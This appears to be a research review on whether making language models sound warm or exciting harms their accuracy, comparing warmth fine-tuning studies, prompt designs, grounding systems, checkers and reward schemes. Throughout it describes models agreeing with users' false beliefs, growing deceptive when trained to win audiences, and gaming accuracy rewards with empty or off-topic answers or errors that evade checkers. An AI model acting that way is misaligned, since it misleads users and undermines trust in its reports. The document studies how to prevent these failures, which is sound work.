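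El and Zou measured something close to tone in the campaign speeches, using GPT-4o to identify populist phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken". This language is angrier than that of a product launch, and some of it makes claims, but much of it expresses attitude. It became more common in every trained model with both simulated audiences. When the audience was described only by age, income and similar facts, populist language increased on average by 19.3%, while unsupported numbers didn't increase. Training can evidently make a text more heated without adding unsupported numbers.

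A researcher could test the effect of tone more directly by training two models on audience choices. The first would learn from choices between texts that make the same claims but differ in liveliness, and the second from choices between equally lively texts that make different claims. If the first model became livelier without losing accuracy and the second became less accurate, the danger would come from rewarding the claims people like to hear.

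## Does training a model to sound friendly damage its accuracy?

Rewarding a model for sales changes both its claims and its tone. Other developers want to change only the tone, for example by making a chatbot sound like a supportive friend. Researchers have tested warmth's effect on accuracy more directly than that of any other tone, but the two main studies reach different conclusions about what causes the errors.

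Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer and found that the models then made more factual mistakes. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, trained three models on similar conversations without adding any warmth, and on many tests these models lost at least as much accuracy as warm ones. Neither study tested an exciting tone.

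### Making a model warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues call a model warm if its answers lead users to infer good intentions and to see it as trustworthy, friendly and sociable. They took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online, had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies in a warmer style, and fine-tuned five models on the result: GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and Llama-8b. The number before each "b" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

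The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes the team's rewriting instructions. GPT-4o had to write like someone's "closest and most supportive friend", with reassurance, encouragement and an inclusive "we". It also had to preserve all factual details and add very little. The researchers checked this by comparing 50 of the warm replies with the originals.

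Making a reply warmer can still add claims to it. "You'll be fine," for example, is a prediction, and a model that learns to validate a user's feelings may also learn to validate the user's beliefs. The warm replies may therefore have differed from the originals in content as well as tone, and a check of 50 replies could easily miss this.

People rated the trained models' answers as warmer than the original models' answers. The team also scored warmth automatically, by how much more likely a text is to follow words like "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Shi and colleagues later found that this score agreed with people's judgements of which of two answers was more empathetic only 31% of the time. The human ratings are therefore better evidence that the training made the answers warmer.

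### More mistakes and more agreement

The models answered trivia questions, medical exam questions, and questions about common misconceptions and about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. They replied in their own words, and GPT-4o graded the answers. Training the models to sound warm raised their error rate by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on the misconception questions, 5.4 on the disinformation questions and 4.9 on trivia.

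The researchers also tested the models on questions with an added personal remark or a wrong answer the user believed, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| The user's message | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question with any emotional remark | 8.9 |
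| Question with a sad remark | 11.9 |
| Question with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Question with a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a wrong belief and an emotional remark | 12.1 |

The original models also made more mistakes when the user stated a wrong belief, but the warm models were about 40% more likely to agree with it. Happy or angry remarks didn't significantly change the gap between warm and original models.

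In their abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues report an increase in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points. The averages in the table are all below 13, so the upper part of that range must come from particular models and kinds of message. In their press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) describe warm chatbots as "up to 30% less accurate", which is the extreme result. On plain questions, warm chatbots make an average of about seven more mistakes per 100 answers.

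The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), in a web summary with the same title as the paper, uses the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack as an example. Most models identify this as a hoax, but a warmer one might describe coughing as "an interesting response" and then discuss what is "fascinating" about it. This answer sounds more enthusiastic about the topic than comforting.

In one of the preprint's sample answers, the warm Qwen-32b correctly named Algeria as the North African country where the designer Yves Saint Laurent was born, then added the "fun fact" that his family moved to France when he was six months old. He actually grew up in Algeria and left for Paris in his late teens. The trivia test could miss this error, because a judge checking only for the right country would mark the answer correct. The preprint doesn't show what the original Qwen-32b wrote, so warmth may not have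 caused the error, but a chatty aside is an obvious place for a made-up detail.

### What the warm models still knew

The warm models did about as well as the originals on two standard tests, MMLU for general knowledge and GSM8K for school mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Most of them had kept their general knowledge but made more mistakes in conversation, so a developer who ran only the standard tests would not have noticed the problem.

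Length doesn't explain the errors either. The warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers tended to contain more mistakes. After the team adjusted for length, warm training still added 7.0 percentage points to the error rate.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models to be cold, to test whether any fine-tuning on these conversations would make the models less accurate. GPT-4o produced the cold replies by rewriting the warm ones to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models were about as accurate as the originals or more accurate, with error rates between 3 percentage points higher and 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

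### The same conversations without the warmth

Shi and colleagues argue that this comparison is incomplete because training a model to be cold also changes its tone. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same public source, about ten times as many, and used them to fine-tune three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size. They trained one version of each model on warm rewrites of ChatGPT's replies and another, the neutral-tone control, on the original replies.

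The table shows how scores changed from the untrained models' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. It includes mathematics and the four tests that both teams used in some form. The disinformation questions come from MASK. In the version that Shi and colleagues used, a prompt pressures the model to assert something false, and the score depends on whether the model contradicts the belief it states without that pressure.

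| | Llama, neutral | Llama, warm | Qwen, neutral | Qwen, warm | DeepSeek, neutral | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | −0.14 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.03 | −0.27 | −0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| MASK (honesty) | −0.16 | −0.08 | +0.32 | +0.34 | −0.26 | −0.11 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.05 |
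| MedQA (medicine) | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.09 |

The warm model scored lower than its neutral control in only five of these 15 comparisons, higher in nine, and the same in one. The warm and neutral Llamas both lost 0.09 on TruthfulQA, so the warm model's loss there can't be attributed to warmth.

Shi and colleagues attribute most of the damage to a mismatch between the training data and the tests. The training data consists of rambling conversations with many turns, while the tests are mostly single questions with definite answers. A small model trained on such conversations may get worse at answering those questions, regardless of its tone.

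Some of these scores depend on more than ability. Llama scored only 0.39 on GSM8K before training, and a warm system prompt raised this to 0.65, probably because the long instructions led the model to organise its reasoning. Since a friendly prompt can add 0.26, a loss of 0.14 may partly reflect how the model sets out its answers.

### How far the cold models answer the challenge

The cold models are strong evidence that the conversations alone did not cause the errors, because they trained on the same conversations as the warm models and stayed accurate. Their accuracy also suggests that the errors did not come from factual mistakes GPT-4o introduced when it wrote the warm replies. GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from those replies, so any such mistakes would probably have remained.

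But we can't tell from the cold models how much of the damage came from warmth. In a made-up example, a warm model loses 8 points of accuracy and a cold one loses none. If coldness has no effect, warmth accounts for all 8 points. But if a direct and concise style adds 5 points, then training on the conversations must have removed 5, and warmth only 3. The second case is possible, since cold training made Llama-70b slightly more accurate than the original. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

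The evidence is also uneven across models. Qwen-32b and Llama-70b used the same settings for warm and cold training. GPT-4o's cold training was unstable, so the team had to use a lower learning rate, which changes the model less at each step and could itself have preserved some accuracy. Llama-8b and Mistral-Small had no cold version at all. Llama-8b was also the only model that lost general knowledge, and Shi and colleagues found large losses in the same model without any warmth training. For small models, it therefore remains largely unclear whether warmth or the training itself caused the losses.

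The experiment by Shi and colleagues also has gaps. They trained their neutral control on ChatGPT's original replies and their warm model on rewritten ones. If rewriting also made the replies clearer or more correct, it could have partly hidden any loss of accuracy from warmth. A better control would be trained on replies that the same program rewrote in a neutral tone. Shi and colleagues also trained more heavily than Ibrahim and colleagues, who used half the learning rate and, even counting both passes through their data, about a fifth as many conversations. This could have increased the damage from training itself.

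Shi and colleagues also used less conversational tests. TruthfulQA and MedQA were multiple-choice, whereas the models in Ibrahim and colleagues' study had to answer in their own words. Most of those warm models lost no accuracy on MMLU, which is also multiple-choice, but made more mistakes in free text. Shi and colleagues may therefore have tested warmth on the kind of task where it harms accuracy least.

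Both teams are most likely right about the models they tested. Fine-tuning on old chat logs can damage a small model whatever their tone, and training larger models on warm replies leads to more errors than training them on cold replies from the same conversations. To measure the share of errors due to warmth, someone would have to train the larger models on neutral rewrites and ask them the same open questions, with and without the user's wrong beliefs.

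### Warm training on better-matched data

Shi and colleagues then tried to remove the mismatch. They collected 4,803 examples that resembled their tests more closely, including problems in mathematics, logic and medicine, and had GPT-4o write a warm answer to each. Training on these answers caused much less damage. Llama lost 0.01 on GSM8K and nothing on TruthfulQA or TriviaQA, and DeepSeek lost nothing on any of the three.

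MASK scores, by contrast, fell in all three models after warm training, by 0.23 for Llama, 0.09 for Qwen and 0.13 for DeepSeek. The test has only 125 items, so each drop has a rough margin of error of 0.11 or 0.12. Llama's drop is well outside that margin, DeepSeek's is barely outside it, and Qwen's could be chance. The training set contained nothing from MASK, but scores on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA held up even though it contained nothing from them either.

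This experiment had no neutral-tone control, a weakness that Shi and colleagues criticise. It did include a second version of each model, trained on the same questions but with a tone that depended on the subject: direct for mathematics, firm when the user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. On MASK, the models trained to be warm about everything scored 0.15, 0.29 and 0.07 lower than these second versions. This suggests that indiscriminate warmth is a cause, but the firm answers may have taught the second versions to resist false claims, which is a change of content as well as tone.

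In the earlier experiment with chat logs, however, the warm models did better on MASK than their neutral controls in all three cases, so warmth evidently doesn't lower this score in every kind of training. The drop of 0.23 is a reason to suspect that a friendly model gives in more easily when pressed to say something false, but the test needs to be repeated with a neutral control and more questions.

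### Warmth by prompt and by reward

Ibrahim and colleagues used a system prompt to ask Llama-70b, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o for warmth. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after fine-tuning, but it dropped by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when the user stated a wrong belief. Fine-tuning data can't have caused these drops, because the models were only prompted to be warm.

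Shi and colleagues used the same prompt with GPT-4o-mini, and its score on TriviaQA fell from 0.732 to 0.620. They point out that the test requires an exact match with the expected answer, so a model can lose marks for phrasing a correct answer differently. Besides warmth, the prompt asked for an informal style with conversational asides, which could easily prevent an exact match. A separate prompt that made emotional connection the "highest priority" lowered the score only to 0.720. If warmth itself had caused the larger drop, this second prompt should have lowered the score at least as much.

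The results for Llama 3.1 8B are harder to dismiss. With the same warm prompt, its score on a test of medical reasoning halved, from 0.434 to 0.217. GPT-4o marked that test by comparing the meaning of each answer with the correct one, so phrasing shouldn't have mattered much. Llama's TruthfulQA score also fell, from 0.743 to 0.579. But the warm prompt slightly raised Llama's trivia score and GPT-4o-mini's medical reasoning score. It also raised GPT-4o-mini's score on MASK from 0.120 to 0.440.

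A warm prompt can thus seriously harm one model's answers on a subject without harming another's. The prompt's wording also matters. *FIGS* (2026) reports that a prompt designed to keep models warm but firm under pressure cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in four recent models.

Shi and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training favours those that earn a higher reward. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B mainly for empathy, as scored by a model judge. The reward also included the judge's rating of accuracy, but the judge had no correct answers to check against. The model's empathy score on a set of counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its scores on TriviaQA and MASK each fell by about 0.06 and its mathematics score didn't change. This was a single run with no neutral reward for comparison, so it is only weak evidence that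 training for empathy caused the losses.

The two teams' results on sad users also conflict. Shi and colleagues placed sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks before or after questions. The remarks lowered the warm models' scores about as much as the untrained models' scores, or less, but should have lowered them more if warmth makes a model especially unreliable with emotional users. On trivia, the untrained Llama lost 0.04 and the warm Llama 0.05, while the untrained DeepSeek lost 0.04 and the warm DeepSeek 0.01. On medical reasoning, the untrained Llama lost 0.14 and the warm one only 0.04, partly because the untrained model sometimes referred the user to crisis support when it should have answered. These warm models were trained on the better-matched data, which may have made them steadier.

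### From warmth to excitement

A warm tone is aimed at the user, so a warm model's typical errors should be the ones that avoid contradicting people or giving them bad news, such as agreeing with false beliefs and softening corrections. An exciting tone is aimed at the subject, so we should expect inflated findings, invented details and missing caveats. The sleep app company might get the same false paragraph from both models, but only because the user in this case is also selling the app.

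Research on personality supports the distinction. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026), 13 small models played 275 characters and responded to opinions that ended with questions like "Don't you agree?" The researchers rated each character's agreeableness with a questionnaire about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often. Psychologists usually count enthusiasm as part of extraversion, a separate trait that the study did not measure.

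Most of the characters, however, agreed with the user less than the model did without one. Llama 3.1 8B had a sycophancy score of 0.36 by default and averaged 0.05 in character. Asking a model to be an excited presenter could therefore make it less likely to agree with the user, even if it made the presenter's claims about the product less reliable. This inference is tentative because the study covered opinions, not facts, and a program classified the answers by keywords.

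Friendly and exciting tones also overlap. The instructions for the cold replies banned exclamation marks, emotional language and encouraging words as well as expressions of care. The warm and cold models therefore also differed in liveliness, which may have caused some of the warm models' extra errors. The emotion vectors in Claude are evidence against this explanation, since even the "calm" vector increased sycophancy.

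A test of accuracy needs to let the model write freely, whatever type of error it measures. Most of the warm models kept their MMLU scores but made more mistakes in conversation, and the same could be true of the passionate persona that Izawa and colleagues tested on MMLU.

Sounding exciting could harm accuracy more than sounding friendly, because it can make answers longer. The warm models wrote shorter answers than the original models, partly because their training examples added little text. In the experiment by De Lima and colleagues, the sensationalist restatements were much longer than the original texts, which left more room for false details like the one about Yves Saint Laurent.

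An experimenter could separate the effects of warmth and enthusiasm by giving a model the note about the sleep app's eight-minute benefit and having users say they believe the benefit is larger or smaller than that. ChatGPT's separate settings for the two tones would make this easy to try.

| The user's mistaken belief | Expected error of a warm answer | Expected error of an exciting answer |
|---|---|---|
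| The volunteers fell asleep half an hour sooner | Agrees | Agrees, or makes the benefit sound even larger |
| The volunteers fell asleep no sooner than before | Agrees | Corrects the user, but may exaggerate the benefit |

The second user is the better test of whether enthusiasm affects a model the way warmth does. A model that agrees with this user protects the user's feelings but makes the product look worse, while one that replies with an inflated benefit puts the product ahead of the user's feelings. If an enthusiastic model agreed with both users as readily as a warm one, the research on warmth would be a good guide to the effects of excitement. If it agreed only with the first, experiments that measure sycophancy would miss much of the harm.

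## Can a model be built or trained to sound exciting and stay accurate?

The sleep app company wants a paragraph that is both lively and true. It can change the prompt, control which facts the model uses, check each draft, or retrain the model. Changing the prompt costs the least and retraining costs the most. Only one experiment below, from 2020, trained a system to sound exciting. The others tested warmth, creative writing, advertising or factual answers.

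### Better instructions

A prompt that asks for a different tone can also specify what must stay the same. In experiments by Belem and colleagues, prompts that included an instruction to preserve a finding's certainty removed most of the extra distortion that came with news style.

*FIGS* tests much longer instructions in conversations with a simulated user, each with five user messages and five replies. In 390 of the 500 scenarios, the user tries to draw the model into sycophancy. For example, a team lead wants a complaint to say that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, but has no evidence of intent. The other 110 scenarios test whether the model responds properly to what users reveal about their feelings and circumstances.

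The researchers compared three system prompts. The first described a warm, witty and energetic "AI friend". The second, a factual prompt, required a neutral tone and strict attention to evidence. The third combined the rules about evidence with a friendly tone. The table shows how often each model failed. "Cold" means that the model ignored, distorted or overrode what the user had shared.

| | Sycophantic: energetic | Sycophantic: combined | Sycophantic: factual | Cold: energetic | Cold: combined | Cold: factual |
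|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 10.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% | 16.2% | 5.5% | 0.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 0.9% | 41.8% |

The combined prompt cut sycophancy by about half or more without making the models colder. But the friendly tone still left sycophancy 5 to 18 points higher than it was with the factual prompt.

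The researchers tuned the combined prompt by hand using the same rules that the judge applied, so the result probably overstates how well the prompt works. The prompt was also much less effective in the 110 conversations about feelings. GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic in 14.5% of them with either the energetic or the combined prompt. Switching from the energetic to the combined prompt lowered GLM's rate only from 50.0% to 47.3%, and DeepSeek's from 37.3% to 34.5%.

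This test measured warmth, so it may be weak evidence about excitement. The combined prompt discouraged "exaggerated enthusiasm", so part of the improvement may have come from avoiding the tone the app company wants.

One of its rules would suit press releases well. When the model writes something the user could send, it must keep the qualifiers and any contrary facts, and it must not make claims sound more certain from one draft to the next. The limit on certainty matters because 94% of the sycophantic passages that the judge quoted came after the first reply. A company that keeps asking for a punchier draft might end up with an exaggerated one, even if the first was accurate.

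A prompt is easy to write, but the model has to follow it every time. When El and Zou trained models to win over an audience, deception increased even though the models were instructed to be truthful.

### Facts first, appeal afterwards

A developer can leave the model less to decide by choosing the facts before it starts writing. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, describes AI Realtor, a system that writes advertisements for homes in this way. It starts from a list of attributes, such as the price, floor area and number of bathrooms, and has three parts:

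- The grounding module estimates how strongly the attributes support each of many selling points, such as "bright room" or "prime location". Each selling point gets a score *s* from 0 to 1, and the module keeps those that score at least 0.5.
- The personalisation module adjusts the scores to the buyer, who has rated the importance of each selling point from 1 to 5. With rating *r*, the new score is *s* + 0.01 × (*r* − 2), so even the highest rating adds only 0.03.
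- The marketing module compares the home with similar listings and looks for selling points on which it ranks in the top 30%.

GPT-4o then writes the advertisement from the attributes and the chosen selling points. The third part helps most with exciting text because it looks for something that really is unusual. One advertisement described a flat's built-in storage as "a rarity in similarly priced listings", and a buyer gave this as a reason for preferring it. The method can also produce claims that are true but baffling. Another buyer read that a flat was in the top 2% for amenities and called the claim "nonsense".

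About 100 people who knew the Chicago housing market each compared ten pairs of advertisements. AI Realtor won 70% of its comparisons with advertisements by professional estate agents. The agents did not know each buyer's preferences, but a version of the system without personalisation also beat them, scoring 1,151 to their 947 on a rating scale like the one used for chess players. GPT-4o scored 1,052 when it was simply given the attributes.

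Yang measured faithfulness with a simple fraction:

faithfulness = attributes described correctly / listed attributes mentioned

For attributes that need only be roughly right, such as the address, a judge scored each description out of ten, and Yang averaged the scores and divided by ten. AI Realtor was more faithful than the estate agents on attributes that must be exact and about as faithful on the others. Some of the agents' errors were harmless rounding, such as "nearly 2,000" square feet for 1,828.

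This formula can miss the worst errors. If an advertisement gives the correct price and number of bathrooms but also mentions a made-up view of the lake, it scores 2/2, because the view isn't on the list. Leaving out a drawback doesn't lower the score either.

The system is also less accurate on the selling points that make an advertisement exciting. Its grounding module was right about 78% of the time for concrete selling points, such as layout, but only 61% for subjective ones, such as ambience. Even when a prediction counts as correct, the claim may be false, because the module learned from labels based partly on agents' own advertisements. It may have learned to predict when agents call a room bright, whether or not it is.

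According to the technical details, the system passes the ten highest-scoring selling points to the model. If a home has only four good ones, the other six could be poorly supported. Demanding five thrilling reasons to download the sleep app could cause the same problem. A safer system would give the model fewer points when a home has fewer good ones.

Most of the work is preparation. Yang used about 50,000 listings and reduced 112,688 extracted keywords to an organised set of selling points. The sleep app company has only a short note, so an employee could list the facts by hand. The employee would also need to mark the lack of a comparison group as a fact every version must include, because a system that chooses only attractive facts will tend to leave out the caveats.

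### Checking each draft

The company could instead let the model write freely and then compare the draft with the note. If a checker finds an unsupported claim, the system can discard the draft or ask the model to fix the sentence.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, checked answers with a program that extracts the claims and searches the web for evidence. The program originally took about two minutes per answer, but they reduced this to under five seconds by running many of the steps at once. To prepare training examples, they had a model write ten answers to each question and kept the most accurate. A company could choose among ten advertisements in the same way, though it should check them against its own note as well as the web.

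The harder problem is that checkers make mistakes. In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find unsupported content and compared its results with human labels. It flagged 61% of the summaries that contained unsupported content, and 81% of its flags were correct. GPT-4o flagged 86% of them, but only half of its flags were correct. A company must therefore decide whether it would rather miss more errors or discard more good drafts.

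Suppose 20 of 100 exciting drafts contain an unsupported claim, and the checker catches 61% of those 20 drafts without rejecting any good ones. About 8 bad drafts will pass along with the 80 good ones, so 9% of the accepted drafts will still contain an unsupported claim.

If made-up details make drafts livelier and the company publishes the liveliest draft that passes, that draft will be wrong more than 9% of the time. Choosing at random among the accepted drafts would avoid this increase but give up some excitement. Running a second, different checker on the liveliest draft is probably better.

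Repairing a text is harder than rejecting it because the checker has to find the exact words that are wrong. The checker that Yu and colleagues trained scored only 52 out of 100 on summaries for the overlap between the words it marked and those that people marked. A repair can also make the text dull again. If the model changes "makes you fall asleep sooner" back to "may help you fall asleep sooner", it has to make the text exciting in another way, perhaps through the rhythm or the opening sentence.

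The system also needs a separate check for missing caveats, which these checkers don't look for.

### What to reward

Retraining could make accurate exciting text the model's normal output, so that fewer drafts need repair. The developer first has to decide what to reward. Let *T* be a text's score for excitement, *U* the number of invented or inflated claims in it, and *M* the number of missing caveats. The goal is then to

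maximise the average of *T*, subject to *U* ≤ *a* and *M* ≤ *b*

where *a* and *b* are limits that the developer sets, ideally zero. A common shortcut is to combine the scores in a weighted sum, such as *T* − 3*U*. This puts a price on false claims, and a model will pay it whenever the extra excitement is worth more.

The table shows four made-up drafts with no missing caveats. The first two are about an impressive finding, and the last two are about the sleep app's eight minutes.

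| Draft | Excitement (*T*) | Unsupported claims (*U*) | Weighted sum (*T* − 3*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressive finding, accurate | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Impressive finding, with an invented survey | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Eight minutes, accurate | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Eight minutes, with an invented survey | 9 | 1 | 6 |

The weighted sum gives the accurate draft the higher score for the impressive finding, but gives the false draft the higher score for the sleep app. With a limit of zero, the accurate draft is chosen in both cases.

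A larger penalty would fix this example, but if it is very large, the model learns to say as little as possible, because the checker wrongly flags some true claims and the model is penalized for those too. A limit on the average number of false claims is also weaker than a limit on each text. If the developer allows an average of one false claim per ten texts, the model can put it in the text about the dullest finding, where it adds the most excitement.

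Yu and colleagues tested something close to a limit on each text, but they rewarded good creative writing instead of excitement. The model received the writing reward only if the checker found nothing unsupported. Otherwise, it received a penalty equal to the unsupported share of the text. During training, they also shifted the tasks from almost entirely creative writing to almost entirely summaries and factual questions. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a small model.

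| Training | Summaries with unsupported content | Creative writing score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34% | 16.95 |
| Reward for faithfulness only | 0.72% | 9.74 |
| Reward for writing only | 24.31% | 43.35 |
| Weighted sum of the two | 3.73% | 28.83 |
| Conditional writing reward, creative tasks first | 1.08% | 27.54 |
| Conditional writing reward, tasks in random order | 4.09% | 23.65 |
| Conditional writing reward, factual tasks first | 9.64% | 34.30 |

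Training with only the writing reward more than tripled the share of summaries with unsupported content, and the texts grew steadily longer. The complete system reduced the share with unsupported content to 1.08% and still wrote much better than the untrained model.

It is less clear that the conditional reward was responsible. With the tasks in random order, it did slightly worse than the weighted sum on both measures, so much of the gain over the weighted sum may have come from the order of the tasks. The weighted sum was also stricter than the one in my made-up example, because a text with no detected errors always got at least as high a reward as a text with errors, however well written the second text was. The main difference from the conditional reward was that the weighted sum still rewarded better writing when a text was unfaithful.

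Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once and used the same model to give the rewards and count the errors. This checker had missed 39% of the faulty summaries in the earlier test, so the true share is probably higher than 1.08%. Training may also have taught the trained model to make the kinds of error that the checker misses.

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, uses nearly the opposite condition. The model's developers weakened the penalty for false claims when an answer did badly on the medical task, so that the penalty wouldn't interfere with learning to reason. That may make sense early in medical training. In a model for advertisements, it would weaken the penalty for unexciting texts, where the incentive to invent claims is strongest.

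### Accurate but empty

A model can also earn a reward for accuracy without giving better answers. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only the share of true claims, the model wrote shorter and less detailed answers, because it is easier to get a few facts right than many. When they also rewarded detail, the model could still score well by straying from the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in one of their early experiments said he was an immigration lawyer and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

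They therefore combined three rewards. If an answer makes *N* claims and *F* of them are supported, its reward is

*F* / (*N* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*B*

where *B* is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The numbers λ and μ set the weight of detail and overall quality. Across six tests, the trained model's share of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, while its answers contained 23% more supported facts and the judge found them no less helpful.

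The easiest trick for exciting text would be pure puffery. A paragraph that calls the app amazing five times contains no false claims, and it would satisfy a limit on *U*. But it would score zero on the first two terms of the formula above because *F* is zero. One correct claim would score 0.5 on the first term, and ten would score 0.91.

Another trick is to hedge everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a safeguard for models that write image captions. A caption may contain about one hedge per 90 words, and its reward shrinks with each further one:

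new reward = reward × exp(−*c* × excess hedges)

A fixed allowance of hedges wouldn't work for research, because a summary of a weak study may need four in 90 words, and penalising the extra ones would train the model to drop words that keep the summary accurate. A better rule would compare the text with its source and penalise only hedges that the evidence doesn't justify.

### Two kinds of training pairs

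The training examples matter as much as the reward. Two kinds of pairs could help separate excitement from the large claims that often come with it.

In the first kind, both texts make the same claims in different tones:

- Calm: "After a month with the app, 40 volunteers fell asleep eight minutes sooner on average. It is not known whether the app was the cause."
- Exciting: "Eight minutes sooner! That's the average change for 40 volunteers after a month, though nobody yet knows whether the app caused it."

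The developer fine-tunes the model to write the first text when prompted for a calm tone and the second when prompted for an exciting one. Since the two texts differ only in tone, the examples don't train the model to associate excitement with different facts.

In the second kind, both texts are exciting but only one is accurate. The exciting text above could be paired with this one:

- "Eight minutes sooner! That's the average change the app caused in 40 volunteers after a month, and nine in ten would recommend it!"

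In preference training, the developer rewards the model for choosing the accurate text over a false one. If the accurate text were calm and the false one exciting, the model might learn to be calm instead of accurate, so the two should match in tone. They should also be about the same length. Accurate answers tend to be shorter, so Chen and colleagues used only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10% to keep the model from learning to be brief.

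Sancheti, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Rewards Framework for Text Style Transfer*, show what can go wrong with pairs of the first kind. They took exciting sentences from Yelp reviews and paid people to rewrite them as boringly as possible. They trained a small model on about 36,000 pairs to convert sentences in both directions, with one reward for how closely the output's words matched the human version and another for its tone.

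Many of these pairs changed the content. One pair matched "A good choice if you are in the phoenix area" with "a must visit", and another matched "acceptable food" with "good food". A model trained on such pairs learns to make a review more favourable as it makes it more exciting. Given a sentence about "acceptable food and beers with live music sometimes", the trained model wrote "great food, great beers, and great music." It changed the food from "acceptable" to "great" and dropped "sometimes", so a reader might expect music every night.

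When making text more exciting, the new system matched the human-written versions better than an earlier system did (0.088 against 0.071, where 1 is a perfect match), but an automatic classifier judged fewer of its sentences exciting (74.4% against 81.3%). Human raters preferred the new system's tone in 77% of comparisons and its preservation of content in 69%, so their ratings don't show the trade-off between tone and content that the automatic scores suggest. The models are now very old, but someone still has to check that both texts in each pair of the data make the same claims.

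The pairs should also resemble what users will ask for. Shi and colleagues trained models to be warm, and the models lost much less accuracy when the training examples were closer to the tests than when they came from old chat logs.

### Separating tone inside the model

Some researchers have tried to separate tone from content within the model. Jin and colleagues trained one network both to write headlines from articles and to reconstruct sentences in a certain style, such as romantic or clickbait. Each style had its own parameters in a few parts of the network, meant to capture only that style, and shared the rest. The separation was incomplete, since the clickbait headlines were still slightly less relevant than the plain ones.

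A newer study, *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026), measured whether two traits are linked in a model's activations. Cheung and Yang were concerned that training a model to be warm might make it more willing to help with harmful requests. They suspected that the cause was the training examples, in which a warm assistant usually does what the user wants. So they rewrote the examples to make the users sceptical and blunt, while the assistant stayed warm and calmed the conversation.

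After this training, all four small models tested complied with harmful requests less often. Rewriting only the users' messages also helped, but the models gained little or no warmth. The same idea could be tried with excitement, using training examples in which a lively writer describes weak findings and keeps every caveat.

Cheung and Yang then estimated one direction in the activations for warmth and another for compliance with harmful requests. The table shows the absolute cosine similarity between the two directions.

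| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.846 | 0.074 | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| Ordinary warm training | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Warm replies to blunt users | 0.026 | 0.051 | 0.020 | 0.017 |

In three of the four models, the two directions were less similar after their method than after ordinary warm training. They call this result exploratory, and the differences are tiny. In Llama, the angle between the directions was about 88 degrees after either kind of training.

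A bigger problem with the explanation is that ordinary warm training also reduced the similarity between the directions in all four models, yet it made two of them comply with harmful requests more often. If that similarity caused the harm, those two should have become safer. The changes in behaviour are therefore much better evidence for the training method than the drop in similarity is.

Complying with harmful requests is also different from making factual errors. The new training made models refuse more harmful requests but lowered their scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, by 1.5 to 3.9 points.

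Cheung and Yang changed the training data and left the directions themselves alone. A developer could also edit a direction. If **e** is the direction for excitement and **u** is a direction for false statements, both with length 1, then

**e**′ = **e** − (**e** · **u**)**u**

is the part of excitement that doesn't point towards false statements. Pushing the model along **e**′ might make it livelier without that source of error. The closest measurement comes from Glazer and colleagues, who found a similarity of 0.74 between creativity and wrong answers in one model. Removing the overlap would leave a direction with 67% of its original length, so a good part of the creativity might disappear too. The direction for wrong trivia answers may also have little to do with exaggerating a trial, and a model can make the same mistake by other routes.

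### What would count as success

A retrained model could pass a simple accuracy test just by becoming duller or by learning to avoid only the errors its checker could find. A convincing test would need to meet several conditions.

| Condition | False success it would expose |
|---|---|
| Readers who haven't seen the sources find the new model's exciting texts as exciting as the old model's | The model made fewer errors by toning the text down |
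| The test includes tones and topics that were absent from training | The model memorised safe phrases for familiar subjects |
| The sources include weak findings | The model is accurate only when there are few hedges to lose |
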